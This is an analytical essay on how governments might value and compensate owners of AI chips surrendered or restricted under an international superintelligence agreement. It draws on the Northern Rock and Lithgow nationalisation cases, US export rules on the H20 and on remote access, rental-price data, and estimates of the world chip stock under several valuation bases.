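The arbitrators in the Reko Diq case valued the copper mine as if Pakistan had kept its promises. The British Parliament chose a much harsher assumption when it nationalised the bank Northern Rock in February 2008. It told the valuer to price the shares as if the state had stopped supporting the bank, although the support was still in place. The shares had been trading at 90 pence, which valued the whole bank at about £379 million, but under Parliament's assumption they were worth nothing.

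### A bank priced without its rescue

Northern Rock was the fifth largest mortgage lender in the United Kingdom. It financed much of its lending by borrowing on the financial markets, and in August 2007 it could no longer do so. Its assets still exceeded its debts on paper, but it could not raise enough cash to pay its debts as they fell due. On 13 September the BBC reported that the bank needed help, and within days savers withdrew £4.45 billion, nearly 20% of its retail deposits. By the end of the year the Bank of England had lent Northern Rock about £27 billion, and the Treasury had guaranteed another £29 billion.

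The compensation scheme promised shareholders the value of their shares immediately before the takeover. But the independent valuer, Andrew Caldwell, had to assume that the Bank of England and the Treasury had withdrawn their assistance and would offer nothing beyond ordinary market lending. He also had to assume that Northern Rock could not continue as a going concern and was in administration, a form of insolvency. On those assumptions, he valued the shares at nil.

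More than 440 former shareholders appealed. The dispute in the Upper Tribunal's *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011) was largely about the word "withdrawn". Caldwell took it to mean that Northern Rock had repaid its loans by selling assets just before the valuation date. The investment firm Harbinger wanted him to cancel the loans against assets at their book value, or to assume that the Bank had demanded its money but not yet received it. Harbinger argued that either reading would leave the shares with substantial value.

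A hypothetical bank shows how much one word can matter. Suppose it has £100 billion of mortgages and £98 billion of debts, including £25 billion owed to the central bank. If it settles that £25 billion by handing over mortgages with the same book value, it keeps £75 billion of mortgages against £73 billion of debts, which leaves £2 billion for shareholders. If it has to sell in a frozen market at 90% of book value, it must sell £27.8 billion of mortgages to raise the £25 billion. That leaves £72.2 billion of mortgages against £73 billion of debts, so the shareholders get nothing. The tribunal agreed with Caldwell's reading and let the nil valuation stand.

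Shareholders had already challenged the assumptions in *SRM Global Master Fund LP v The Commissioners of Her Majesty's Treasury*. They argued that Northern Rock was a going concern with good mortgages and that the scheme would give the government an unfair profit. The High Court rejected the claim in February 2009, and the Court of Appeal did so in July. Both reasoned that Northern Rock would have failed without public money. The Bank of England lends in such cases to protect the financial system, and its governor said in 1993 that it tries to structure the loans so that shareholders bear losses first.

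The shareholders then went to the European Court of Human Rights, where they compared the government to someone who saves a perishable asset and deserves a reward but not the asset itself. In *Grainger and Others v. The United Kingdom* (2012), the court unanimously declared the complaint inadmissible. It gives governments wide discretion over economic policy and overrules only choices that are "manifestly without reasonable foundation". It accepted that paying shareholders for value created by the rescue would encourage other banks to count on being rescued.

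The Northern Rock case gives a government little reason to pay nothing for chips. The bank's value depended on loans that the state had no duty to make, while a company that lawfully rents out chips does not depend on the state for its income. An owner who relies on public support is a closer comparison. On the figures used earlier, discounting at 5.9% instead of 10% raises the example H100's income value from $19,300 to $20,600. If the owner could borrow at the lower rate only because a government guaranteed its loans, a valuer following the Northern Rock approach would deduct the extra $1,300.

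### "Reasonably related" to value

The European Court of Human Rights took its standard from *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986), its ruling on an earlier British nationalisation. The owners of aircraft and shipbuilding companies nationalised in 1977 accepted that the state could take the companies over, but complained that it had paid a fraction of their value. The European Convention on Human Rights protects property without expressly mentioning compensation. The court held that a state must normally pay an amount "reasonably related" to the property's value, but may pay less than full market value for purposes such as economic reform.

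Much of the dispute was about the valuation date. The Labour Party, which had promised the nationalisation, won office in an election on 28 February 1974. Parliament based compensation on share prices over the six months ending that day, so the prices were more than three years old when the state took the companies. Most of the shares in the case had never traded on the stock exchange, so the negotiators had to estimate what investors would have paid for them.

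| Company | Compensation | Owners' valuation at the takeover | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Aircraft Corporation | £95 million | £275 million to £350 million | 27% to 35% |
| Vickers Shipbuilding | £14.5 million | £25 million | 58% |
| Yarrow Shipbuilders | £6 million | £16 million | 38% |
| Vosper Thornycroft | £5.3 million | £37.7 million | 14% |
| Hall Russell | £1.5 million | £3.5 million | 43% |

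The government generally neither accepted nor challenged the owners' valuations. Part of the gap comes from the premium buyers pay for control of a company, which the formula excluded. Profit growth explains much of the rest. British Aircraft Corporation's pre-tax profit rose from £13.7 million in 1973 to £39.9 million in 1976. Vosper Thornycroft held £5.5 million in cash at the takeover, before subtracting its debts, which was slightly more than its total compensation.

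The court still found no violation. It thought that a government nationalising a whole industry needs a single formula, fixed in advance, and that the nationalisation plan could have distorted prices at any later date. The formula also protected owners whose companies lost value after 1974, though not the owners of the shipbuilder Drypool, which ministers dropped from the plan when it became insolvent. The public therefore kept later gains in value and avoided at least one large loss. A later Conservative government agreed that the terms were "grossly unfair" to some companies, but kept them because many people had already sold shares on that basis.

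European chip owners could therefore receive much less than market value and still lose a legal challenge. In the Court of Appeal's Northern Rock decision, Lord Justice Laws expected compensation close to full value when a state takes a single property for a local purpose, but not necessarily when the purpose is a matter of "high politics". An international agreement on superintelligence would surely count as high politics. Foreign owners may do better, because the court in Lithgow held that the Convention's reference to international law on compensation protects only foreigners.

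Britain has since gone further in a case about national security. The government ordered the investment group LetterOne to sell the broadband company Upp because it feared Russia might put pressure on the group's ultimate owners. LetterOne had invested £143.7 million and said bidders offered less because they knew it had to sell. In *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that the sale price was enough. The judges were inclined to see the order as a control on the use of property, but would have reached the same result if it had been a taking.

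A government that ordered owners to sell their chips to approved data centres could rely on this decision. But LetterOne could choose any buyer that posed no security risk, so owners who could sell only to two or three approved operators would have a stronger complaint about the price.

### What Nvidia lost on the H20

A rule can also destroy much of a chip's value while its owner keeps it. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with performance within earlier US export limits. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. In the quarter that ended that month, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock it no longer expected to sell and supplies it had committed to buy. It also reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

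Adding the charge to the lost sales would exaggerate the loss, because the charge is for costs and the lost sales are revenue before costs are deducted. Suppose a chip costs $6,000 to make and would have sold for $12,000. If the rule leaves it worthless, the manufacturer records a $6,000 charge and loses a $12,000 sale. It is $12,000 worse off, not $18,000, because the sale would have covered the cost of making the chip. For chips it never made, the manufacturer loses only the $6,000 profit on each.

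The US government does not appear to have compensated Nvidia for either loss. In August 2025, officials instead said they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales to China. Some of the stock proved to be worth more than Nvidia had assumed. The company sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge.

The rules changed again in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against licences for certain chips going to China with case-by-case review. A valuer who had assumed a permanent ban in April 2025 would have set the price too low if buyers already expected some relief. If a chip is worth $12,000 with a licence and $2,000 without one, and buyers see a 30% chance of a licence, its market value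 is $5,000. A statute that required the valuer to treat the ban as permanent would cost the owner $3,000.

### Did the remote-access rule lower rents?

Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips could still rent them in other countries. The United States restricted this in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to prevent the use of remote computing to get around existing restrictions.

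Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the terms, which took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 H100s provide. The rule applies worldwide and also covers customers from other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

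Rents for the B300, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, fell at about the same time. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that the price on one index dropped from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Ronit Jain, whose company publishes the index, says that Asian data centres with Chinese customers now have spare capacity and are trying to rent it to Americans.

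The timing fits, but the index covers more than two weeks before the government announced the rule. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. The rule may have caused some of that excess, but new data centres could have produced a similar fall in rents. Rents had also climbed a long way from $4.55 a year earlier and may have risen too far. New B300 orders still take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, which suggests demand remains strong, although those delays do not affect chips already installed.

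The rule probably contributed, but nobody can yet say how much. For a B300 that customers rent 80% of the time, the 53-cent fall costs its owner about $3,700 a year. If the rule caused half of the fall, a claim based on all of it would be twice what it should be.

Stan also reports that a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. That is more than five times the $600,000 that Cao and colleagues gave for a system of eight slightly older B200s. Part of the difference pays smugglers for their risk. A scheme has to specify which market's prices count, since an owner could not lawfully obtain the Shenzhen price.

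### One cluster under three sets of rules

Suppose a company must surrender 1,000 H100s like the one valued earlier, each with three years of life left. A cluster of that size could exceed the draft treaty's limit on training runs, 10^24 operations, in about a month. Assume that a ban on runs above that limit would reduce the cluster's rent by 25%, because customers who wanted to train large models would leave. The market values in the table are based on buyers reducing their offers by the same proportion as their expected income. The last column excludes scrap value.

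| Basis | All uses allowed | Large training runs banned | All use banned permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income value | $19.3 million | $11.0 million | $0 |
| Fair market value | $18.5 million | $10.5 million | $0 |
| Book value before any write-down | $15.0 million | $15.0 million | $15.0 million |
| Replacement cost, depreciated for age only | $15.0 million | $15.0 million | $15.0 million |

If all uses are allowed, the choice between these four bases changes the payment by at most $4.3 million. Banning large training runs lowers rent by 25% but reduces the income value by 43%, or $8.3 million, because running costs stay the same. Banning all use removes the remaining $11 million.

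The new rules may also reduce book value and replacement cost. Once the company expected a ban, its accountants would normally have to write the chips down, as Nvidia did with its H20 stock in the same quarter as the licence requirement. A valuer using replacement cost could likewise deduct for a loss of usefulness unrelated to age. A scheme based on either figure should state whether it allows these deductions. Otherwise, the government could lower its bill by announcing the ban first.

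Most of the proposals let approved data centres keep running chips, so assuming a ban on all use would also be inaccurate under them. If moving the cluster to such a site cost $2 million, an operator there could pay up to $17.3 million for it. Even if every chip had to stay off for two years, the cluster would be worth about $4.4 million today for its final year of work. Parliament's assumptions about Northern Rock described what would probably have happened without the rescue, but telling a valuer that nobody may ever use the chips would make sense only if the agreement required that.

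The fairest starting point is to assume that the owner could use the cluster for anything that was lawful before governments proposed the agreement. The cluster's income value is then $19.3 million, or $11 million in a country that had banned large training runs years earlier for its own reasons.

### Which day should set the price?

Suppose a used H100 sells for $18,500 before anyone expects an agreement. Governments sign one six months later, and owners surrender their chips six months after that. Ageing lowers the chip's price by 4% each month, as in the earlier price-list example, and a ban on large training runs lowers it by another 43%.

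| Valuation date | Price after ageing alone | Price with the ban included |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | $18,500 | Not applicable |
| At signature | $14,500 | $8,300 |
| At surrender | $11,300 | $6,500 |

Valuing the chip at a date before the announcement keeps the agreement from affecting the price, and Lithgow shows that European judges will accept a date several years old. But the owner would use the chip for another year and then receive the price of a chip one year younger, which is $7,200 too much if only ageing has changed the price. If a shortage doubled prices during that year, the owner would instead be in the position of British Aircraft Corporation and receive far too little.

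The day the agreement is signed is a convenient valuation date because everyone can verify it. But the terms of a major agreement would probably leak during negotiations, so the price on that day would already include much of the ban's effect. Owners would also be treated differently depending on how well their governments kept secrets.

The day of surrender best matches what the owner physically gives up. The European court has said elsewhere that compensation should normally reflect the property's value on the day the owner loses it. But by then the market price would already reflect the full effect of the ban, and a government could reduce the payment further by delaying, as American officials did with wartime freighters.

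Different parts of the calculation can use different dates. A scheme could use the rules from before the announcement and the chip's age and condition on the day of surrender, which gives $11,300 in this example. It would still need to adjust for market changes unrelated to the agreement, except any rise caused by government demand, which American law excludes. The European Commission of Human Rights suggested in Lithgow that the owners could at most have asked for an adjustment in line with share prices generally. Chips have no equally neutral index, because the agreement would affect all of their rents. Prices for ordinary servers might help, but they would not reflect a boom in AI.

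Speculators might also buy chips after the announcement. The hedge fund SRM Global bought all its Northern Rock shares after the Bank of England had announced its support. If a trader could buy an H100 for $6,500 and surrender it for $11,300, the profit would go to someone who had lost nothing. A government might want to pay later buyers no more than they had spent. That could hurt the original owners, because buyers will offer close to $11,300 only if the right to that compensation passes to them with the chip. Publishing the formula early and letting the right pass to buyers would protect owners who need to sell before the surrender date and leave speculators little to gain.

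## The bill for the world's AI chips under each basis

No government keeps a register of AI chips, so a valuer pricing the world's stock would first have to count it. The best public count comes from the research group Epoch AI. Extending it to the end of 2026 gives an estimate of about $740 billion paid by owners for their chips, excluding servers and buildings. On that estimate, the chips' book value is $510 billion to $585 billion, and their market value and replacement cost are close to that range. Their income value at current rents is more than twice as high.

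### Counting the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips the main designers have delivered and multiplies them by the average price that the final user paid. Because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, the report values those at the price Google paid its suppliers. It does not deduct retired chips, which are few compared with recent purchases.

The costs in Epoch AI's quarterly table add up to $10 billion for 2022, $32 billion for 2023, $108 billion for 2024 and $135 billion for the first nine months of 2025. The table is incomplete for the last quarter of 2025. Makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents that quarter, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. At each maker's average price in the previous quarter, those chips cost about $61 billion, which brings the 2025 total to $196 billion.

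Spending on all AI chips in 2026 came to an estimated $392 billion if it doubled from the year before, or about $333 billion if it grew by 70%. Doubling is close to the growth at Nvidia, whose data centre revenue rose 110% in a year to $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Investment by the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70% a year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, more than tripled its AI chip revenue in a year, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

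Computing capacity grew faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. At that rate, owners would have added about 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026, for a total of 56 million.

Nvidia's accounts support the earlier figures. The company reported $263.5 billion in revenue from AI computing products between February 2022 and October 2025, according to Epoch AI's notes on its method. The Nvidia chips in the table cost $241 billion over the same period, or 91% of that revenue. Some of the gap is revenue from software, cloud services and server parts. Epoch AI may also have set the price of an H100 too low, since its revenue model suggests an average closer to $30,000 than the $25,000 in the table. The figures for other makers are less certain, but Nvidia chips account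 for about 80% of the total cost.

| Maker | Price paid, 2022 to 2025 | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $278 billion | 13.6 million | $20,400 |
| Google | $25 billion | 3.8 million | $6,500 |
| Huawei | $22 billion | 0.7 million | $31,000 |
| AMD | $12 billion | 1.2 million | $9,900 |
| Amazon | $9 billion | 1.7 million | $5,300 |

Amazon's price is slightly too low because the table has no price for its oldest chips, but the differences between makers are still large enough to rule out a flat price per H100-equivalent. Google would have reason to favour a flat price and China to object to it. At the average across all makers, about $16,500, owners of Google's chips would receive $62 billion for hardware that cost $25 billion, while owners of Huawei's would receive $12 billion for hardware that cost $22 billion.

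Most of the money would go to a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share may since have stopped rising. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia's data centre sales to other customers nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion, or 44% of the total. A scheme would need better ownership records, because Epoch AI assigns chips to owners informally, not by legal title.

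### Chips, servers or whole data centres?

An owner who surrenders a cluster usually gives up servers and network equipment along with the chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a complete server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone. Adding 40% to the $738 billion that owners have paid for chips gives about $1.03 trillion.

Buildings, power lines and cooling make up about a third of the cost of deploying a Blackwell rack, according to the Bank of Italy figures used earlier. Including them therefore raises the hardware bill by about half, to about $1.55 trillion for complete data centres.

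Actual data centres provide a rough check. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and its financial partners raised the same amount for a one-gigawatt Anthropic project. At about $35 billion per gigawatt, $1.55 trillion would pay for 44 gigawatts. The same calculation gives 21 gigawatts for the end of 2025, which fits the world total of "roughly tens of gigawatts" that Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives for that time.

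The multipliers are less reliable for a single owner. New Carlisle has capacity equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. If all its chips are Amazon's Trainium2 and cost $4,000 each, as Epoch AI assumes, they cost $4.2 billion in total, or 12% of the site's cost. A valuer who applied the usual multipliers to that total would get about $9 billion for a site that cost $35 billion.

### Book value when most chips are new

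The table assumes that owners bought each year's chips in the middle of the year and depreciate them evenly. At the end of 2026, a chip from 2024 is two and a half years old and has 37.5% of its cost left on a four-year schedule and 58.3% on a six-year one.

| Year bought | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Price paid | Book value, four-year life | Five-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
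| 2022 | 0.3 million | $10 billion | $0 | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | $32 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | $108 billion | $41 billion | $54 billion | $63 billion |
| 2025 | 14.2 million | $196 billion | $122 billion | $137 billion | $147 billion |
| 2026 (estimate) | 35 million | $392 billion | $343 billion | $353 billion | $359 billion |
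| Total | 56 million | $738 billion | $510 billion | $555 billion | $585 billion |

Depreciating chips over six years instead of four doubled the book value of the example H100, but it adds only 15% to the book value of the whole stock. This is because owners bought more than half of their chips, by cost, in the past year, and very little of that cost has been depreciated yet on any of these schedules.

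A formula shows how this depends on growth. Let I be the yearly rate of spending on the valuation date, g its continuous growth rate and L the depreciation life. Spending s years earlier ran at I·e^(−gs), and a chip of that age has a share 1 − s/L of its cost left. Adding up these remainders for every age from zero to L gives the book value:

B = ∫₀ᴸ I·e^(−gs)·(1 − s/L) ds = I[1/g − (1 − e^(−gL))/(g²L)]

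If spending grows 70% a year, g is ln 1.7, or about 0.53. Book value is then 1.10 times annual spending if chips last four years, 1.22 times if they last five and 1.32 times if they last six. The six-year figure is 19% above the four-year one. If spending doubles every year, the difference shrinks to 15%, as in the table. If spending has been flat for a long time, the formula reduces to I × L/2, and six years gives 50% more than four. The dispute over how long chips last would therefore affect the bill much more if the investment boom ended.

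In the formula, I is the annual rate of spending on the last day, not the past year's total. If spending doubled smoothly during 2026 and totaled $392 billion, it was running at about $543 billion a year by the end of December. The formula then gives $519 billion to $598 billion, about 2% more than the table. Using $392 billion for I would make the result 28% too low.

The 2026 estimate is the main source of uncertainty. With 70% growth, the six-year book value is about $530 billion. If Nvidia's reported revenue is a better guide than Epoch AI's chip prices, the book value is about $630 billion.

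### Market value and replacement cost

The curve that Cao and colleagues fitted to A100 prices can provide a rough market value for the whole stock. If later models lose value along the same curve, starting from the date Nvidia announced them, an H100 will be worth 50% of its original price at the end of 2026 and a B200 will be worth 95%. For March 2026, the curve predicts 73% for an H100, which is close to the one price available, $18,500, or 74% of the $25,000 in Epoch AI's table.

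Owners paid about $12 billion for chips of the A100 generation, which would now be worth almost nothing on this curve. They paid about $155 billion for H100s and other chips of that period, which are now worth about $78 billion. They spent the remaining $571 billion on Blackwell and other recent chips, which are worth about $542 billion if all of them have held their price as well as the B200. That makes the total market value about $620 billion. The total would be $535 billion if recent chips sold second-hand for 80% of what they cost, and $685 billion if recent chips had lost no value and H100 prices had not fallen since March.

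Chips that only their designer uses have no market price. A valuer could use what Google paid for its TPUs, or the much higher cost of buying the same capacity from Nvidia. Google has begun selling TPUs to customers such as Anthropic, and those sales should help settle which figure to use.

Replacement cost depends on what computing capacity costs now. In 2026 owners paid about $392 billion for 35 million H100-equivalents, or $11,200 each, down from $13,800 in 2025. Replacing all 56 million H100-equivalents at the 2026 price would cost about $630 billion, $110 billion less than owners originally paid. Depreciating the old capacity over six years lowers this to about $520 billion. That is less than book value because the price of computing has fallen.

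Prices might fall less when measured by real work than by performance on paper. Epoch AI compares chips by the number of operations they can perform on paper, and on that measure a B200 equals 2.53 H100s. In tests by Cao and colleagues, a B200 did only 1.9 to 2.1 times as much work as an H100. The difference matters a lot to the owner of an H100, but it changes the total by only a few per cent, since most of the world's capacity is already in newer chips.

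Production cost is far lower than any of these figures. Epoch AI estimates that components for the chips four designers produced in 2025 cost about $53 billion, while buyers paid $196 billion for all makers' chips that year. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Part of that margin pays for research, and part is probably a scarcity premium. A government that ordered replacements directly from a manufacturer might negotiate a lower price, but an individual owner has to pay what Nvidia charges.

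### Income value

A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November 2026. It counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the rent was $2.84 per H100-equivalent, close to the $2.74 index price for an H100. A valuer can therefore apply the H100 rent to the whole stock, using the same assumptions as for one chip: 80% occupancy, falling rents and a 10% discount rate. Newer chips cost about $2,200 a year to run per H100-equivalent, compared with $5,500 for an H100. The calculation below counts only the full years left in a six-year life.

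| Year bought | Years left | Income value per H100-equivalent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | $10,000 | $3 billion |
| 2023 | 2 | $14,900 | $19 billion |
| 2024 | 3 | $19,200 | $102 billion |
| 2025 | 4 | $32,100 | $456 billion |
| 2026 | 5 | $36,400 | $1,273 billion |

The total income value is about $1.85 trillion. Rent covers servers and networks as well as chips, so this total should be compared with the $820 billion book value of all that hardware. The chips' proportional share of the income value is about $1.32 trillion.

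Current rents are unusually high. A year earlier, a B300 rented for $4.55 an hour, or $1.80 per H100-equivalent. At that rent, the hardware has an income value of $1.05 trillion, of which the chips account for $750 billion.

Large contracts offer some guidance on which rent to use. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If that growth was steady, OpenAI paid about $2.03 an hour per H100-equivalent, which is between the two rents above. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the price would be $5.70 an hour for each if the second site were free. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic may be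 paying a large premium. Such a contract is therefore a poor guide to what other owners' chips could earn, though it is good evidence of what the owner of the rented chips will lose.

### Adding AI companies' lost profits

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. They would have few chips to surrender, so any large claim from them would be for lost profits.

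Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year in May 2026, up from $9 billion at the start of the year. The table applies the simple model used earlier for a laboratory with $1 billion in revenue.

| Yearly growth for five years | Value at 10% | Value at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $127 billion | $39 billion |
| 50% | $261 billion | $80 billion |
| 100% | $1,099 billion | $337 billion |

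One company's claim could therefore range from a small fraction of the book value of all the world's AI chips to almost twice that value. The highest figure requires revenue to reach $1.44 trillion a year, which seems extravagant, though Anthropic's lawyers would certainly point out that the company's revenue grew tenfold in 2025.

The company would not lose all of these profits if it could keep selling existing models. If a ban on larger training runs lowered its expected growth from 50% to 30% a year, its loss would be the difference between the two rows, which is $133 billion at a 10% discount rate or $41 billion at 25%. This would add 7% to 23% to the chips' six-year book value. A second laboratory with the same prospects would add the same amount.

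Recent sales of the laboratories' shares would be better evidence than this model. An agreement that halved the laboratories' value would add $50 billion to the bill for every $100 billion that investors think they are worth. But a valuer would have to check whether investors already expected restrictions on AI when they set the price.

### The totals

The ratios below compare each basis with book value on a six-year depreciation schedule. The income-value ranges use discount rates of 25.4% and 5.9%, and the replacement-cost ranges allow for different chip prices and useful lives.

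| Basis | Chips only | Range | With servers and networking | Ratio to book value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cost | $740 billion | $680–$795 billion | $1,030 billion | 1.26 |
| Book value, four-year life | $510 billion | $460–$550 billion | $715 billion | 0.87 |
| Book value, five-year life | $555 billion | $500–$595 billion | $775 billion | 0.95 |
| Book value, six-year life | $585 billion | $530–$630 billion | $820 billion | 1.00 |
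| Fair market value | $620 billion | $535–$685 billion | $870 billion | 1.06 |
| Replacement with new capacity | $630 billion | $530–$740 billion | $880 billion | 1.08 |
| The same, depreciated | $520 billion | $470–$585 billion | $730 billion | 0.89 |
| Income value at late-2025 rents | $750 billion | $570–$820 billion | $1,050 billion | 1.28 |
| Income value at late-2026 rents | $1,320 billion | $990–$1,450 billion | $1,850 billion | 2.26 |
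| One laboratory's lost growth, in addition | $133 billion | $41–$133 billion | $133 billion | 0.23 |

Paying for new replacements roughly doubled the compensation for the example H100, but it adds only 8% to six-year book value for the whole stock, because the average chip is so new that its owner would gain little by exchanging it for a new one. The assumption about rents matters most, since a 10% change in rents moves the income value of the chips by about $167 billion, more than twice the difference between four-year and six-year book value.

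### One chip's price and the whole stock

Market prices come from the few chips that change hands, and multiplying such a price by 56 million can understate what the owners would lose or overstate what they would receive if they all had to sell. Suppose five companies each own one chip and value its use at $50,000, $40,000, $30,000, $20,000 and $15,000. The market price is $15,000, because at any higher price the last company would sell. Five chips at that price come to $75,000, but losing them would cost the companies $155,000. If all five had to sell to outsiders whose best offers were $10,000, $8,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $2,000, they would receive $30,000.

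American courts would normally start from the $75,000, since they ignore any extra value that property has to its particular owner. A government could not cut this to $30,000 by arguing that a forced sale of every chip would ruin the price, because the surrender itself would cause that fall. But neither owners nor their lenders should treat the $75,000 as cash that the owners could all have raised.

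The same problem is worse for rents. At the rates assumed above, the world's chips would bring in about $920 billion in their first year. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. The $920 billion is about ten times those two figures combined. Much of the remaining capacity never reaches the rental market. Google and Meta, for instance, use many of their chips to choose which videos and advertisements people see. If they tried to rent those chips out, rental prices would fall.

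Rents also respond strongly to small shifts in demand. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of operating capacity at the end of 2025, and thinks their growth most likely caused rents to rise about 30% in early 2026. If that is right, much of the difference between the two income values in the table comes from competition between two buyers. The lower value is probably safer for the whole stock, but an owner with a signed long-term lease can still claim the rent in its contract.

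### Counting the same income twice

An AI company's profits can be added to a cloud company's rents only if the AI company has subtracted the rent it pays. Suppose an AI company receives $100 million from its customers, pays $60 million to rent chips and $20 million for everything else, and keeps $20 million. The cloud company that owns the chips receives the $60 million, spends $10 million running them and keeps $50 million. Together they stand to lose $70 million. If the AI company claims its income before rent, $80 million, and the cloud company claims its $50 million, the government pays $130 million, which is $60 million too much because both claims include the rent.

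Google could make this mistake even without outside customers, by claiming both the market rent of its TPUs and the profits of products that run on them, without charging those products for the computing. A valuer should either treat the company as one business or deduct rent for the chips from its AI division's profits.

A long lease can split the value of one chip between its owner and the laboratory renting it. If the laboratory pays $2.00 an hour under contract and the market rent is $2.74, the owner loses $2.00 an hour and the laboratory loses a saving of 74 cents. An owner who claimed the market rent would also be claiming the laboratory's 74 cents. For 300,000 H100-equivalents rented around the clock, that overlap comes to $1.9 billion a year. If the laboratory pays more than the market rent, as Anthropic may be doing at Colossus, ending the lease would save it money, which the valuer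 should set against its other losses.

### What a year's delay costs

The chips' book value on a six-year depreciation schedule was about $284 billion at the end of 2025, less than half the figure a year later. A government that budgeted from the 2025 figure would be about $300 billion short at the end of 2026.

The chips that exist at the end of 2026 will lose $123 billion of book value during 2027, but new purchases will probably add far more.

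| Chip spending in 2027 | Book value at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| $134 billion, a third of the 2026 figure | $585 billion, unchanged |
| $392 billion, the same as in 2026 | $821 billion |
| $666 billion, 70% more | $1,073 billion |
| $784 billion, twice as much | $1,181 billion |

Even if investment stopped growing, waiting a year would add $236 billion to the bill, which is more than the difference between any two of book value, market value and replacement cost. If spending kept doubling, the bill at the end of 2027 under a four-year depreciation schedule would be far higher than today's bill under a six-year schedule.

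Limits on new production would stop the growth but create new claims. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies had reached $390 billion by October 2026, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer. This is as much as estimated world spending on AI chips that year, and the totals above exclude it. If every order were cancelled, Nvidia would lose less than the full amount, because suppliers could sell some materials elsewhere. Its much smaller loss on the H20 shows that it would still lose part of the money.

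### Who could afford it?

Total AI investment, including buildings and power, was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The chips' six-year book value equals about seven months of that spending, or about ten months with servers and networking included. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast that the hyperscalers alone would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, though part of this pays for leases and power that they will use later.

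The industry could not easily pay the bill by itself. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building. Many smaller owners have already borrowed against their chips, so their lenders would receive much of any compensation.

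A payment of $585 billion would be large, but governments could afford it. Epoch AI estimates that $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's yearly output and 3% of America's, so the payment would be about 1.8% of American output. It would also be about 8% of the roughly $7 trillion that the US federal government spends in a year, and about 120 times the approved cost of replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment, a programme that Congress left short of money for more than two years.

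If each country paid its own companies, the United States would bear most of the cost, because the five hyperscalers are all American. Their 71% share of the world's capacity would be worth about $415 billion at six-year book value, or somewhat less if much of it is Google's and Amazon's cheaper chips. China had only about a tenth of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips may make up a third of that, by Epoch AI's central estimate, and China would have to decide whether to pay for them.

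Letting owners keep most chips running would cost far less than buying every chip outright. If a ban on large training runs lowered rents by a quarter, as assumed earlier for one cluster, the income value of the world's chips would fall by about 31% at current rents. This is less than the 43% fall for old H100s because running costs take a smaller share of the rent on newer chips. The same percentage of the chips' $620 billion market value is about $195 billion.
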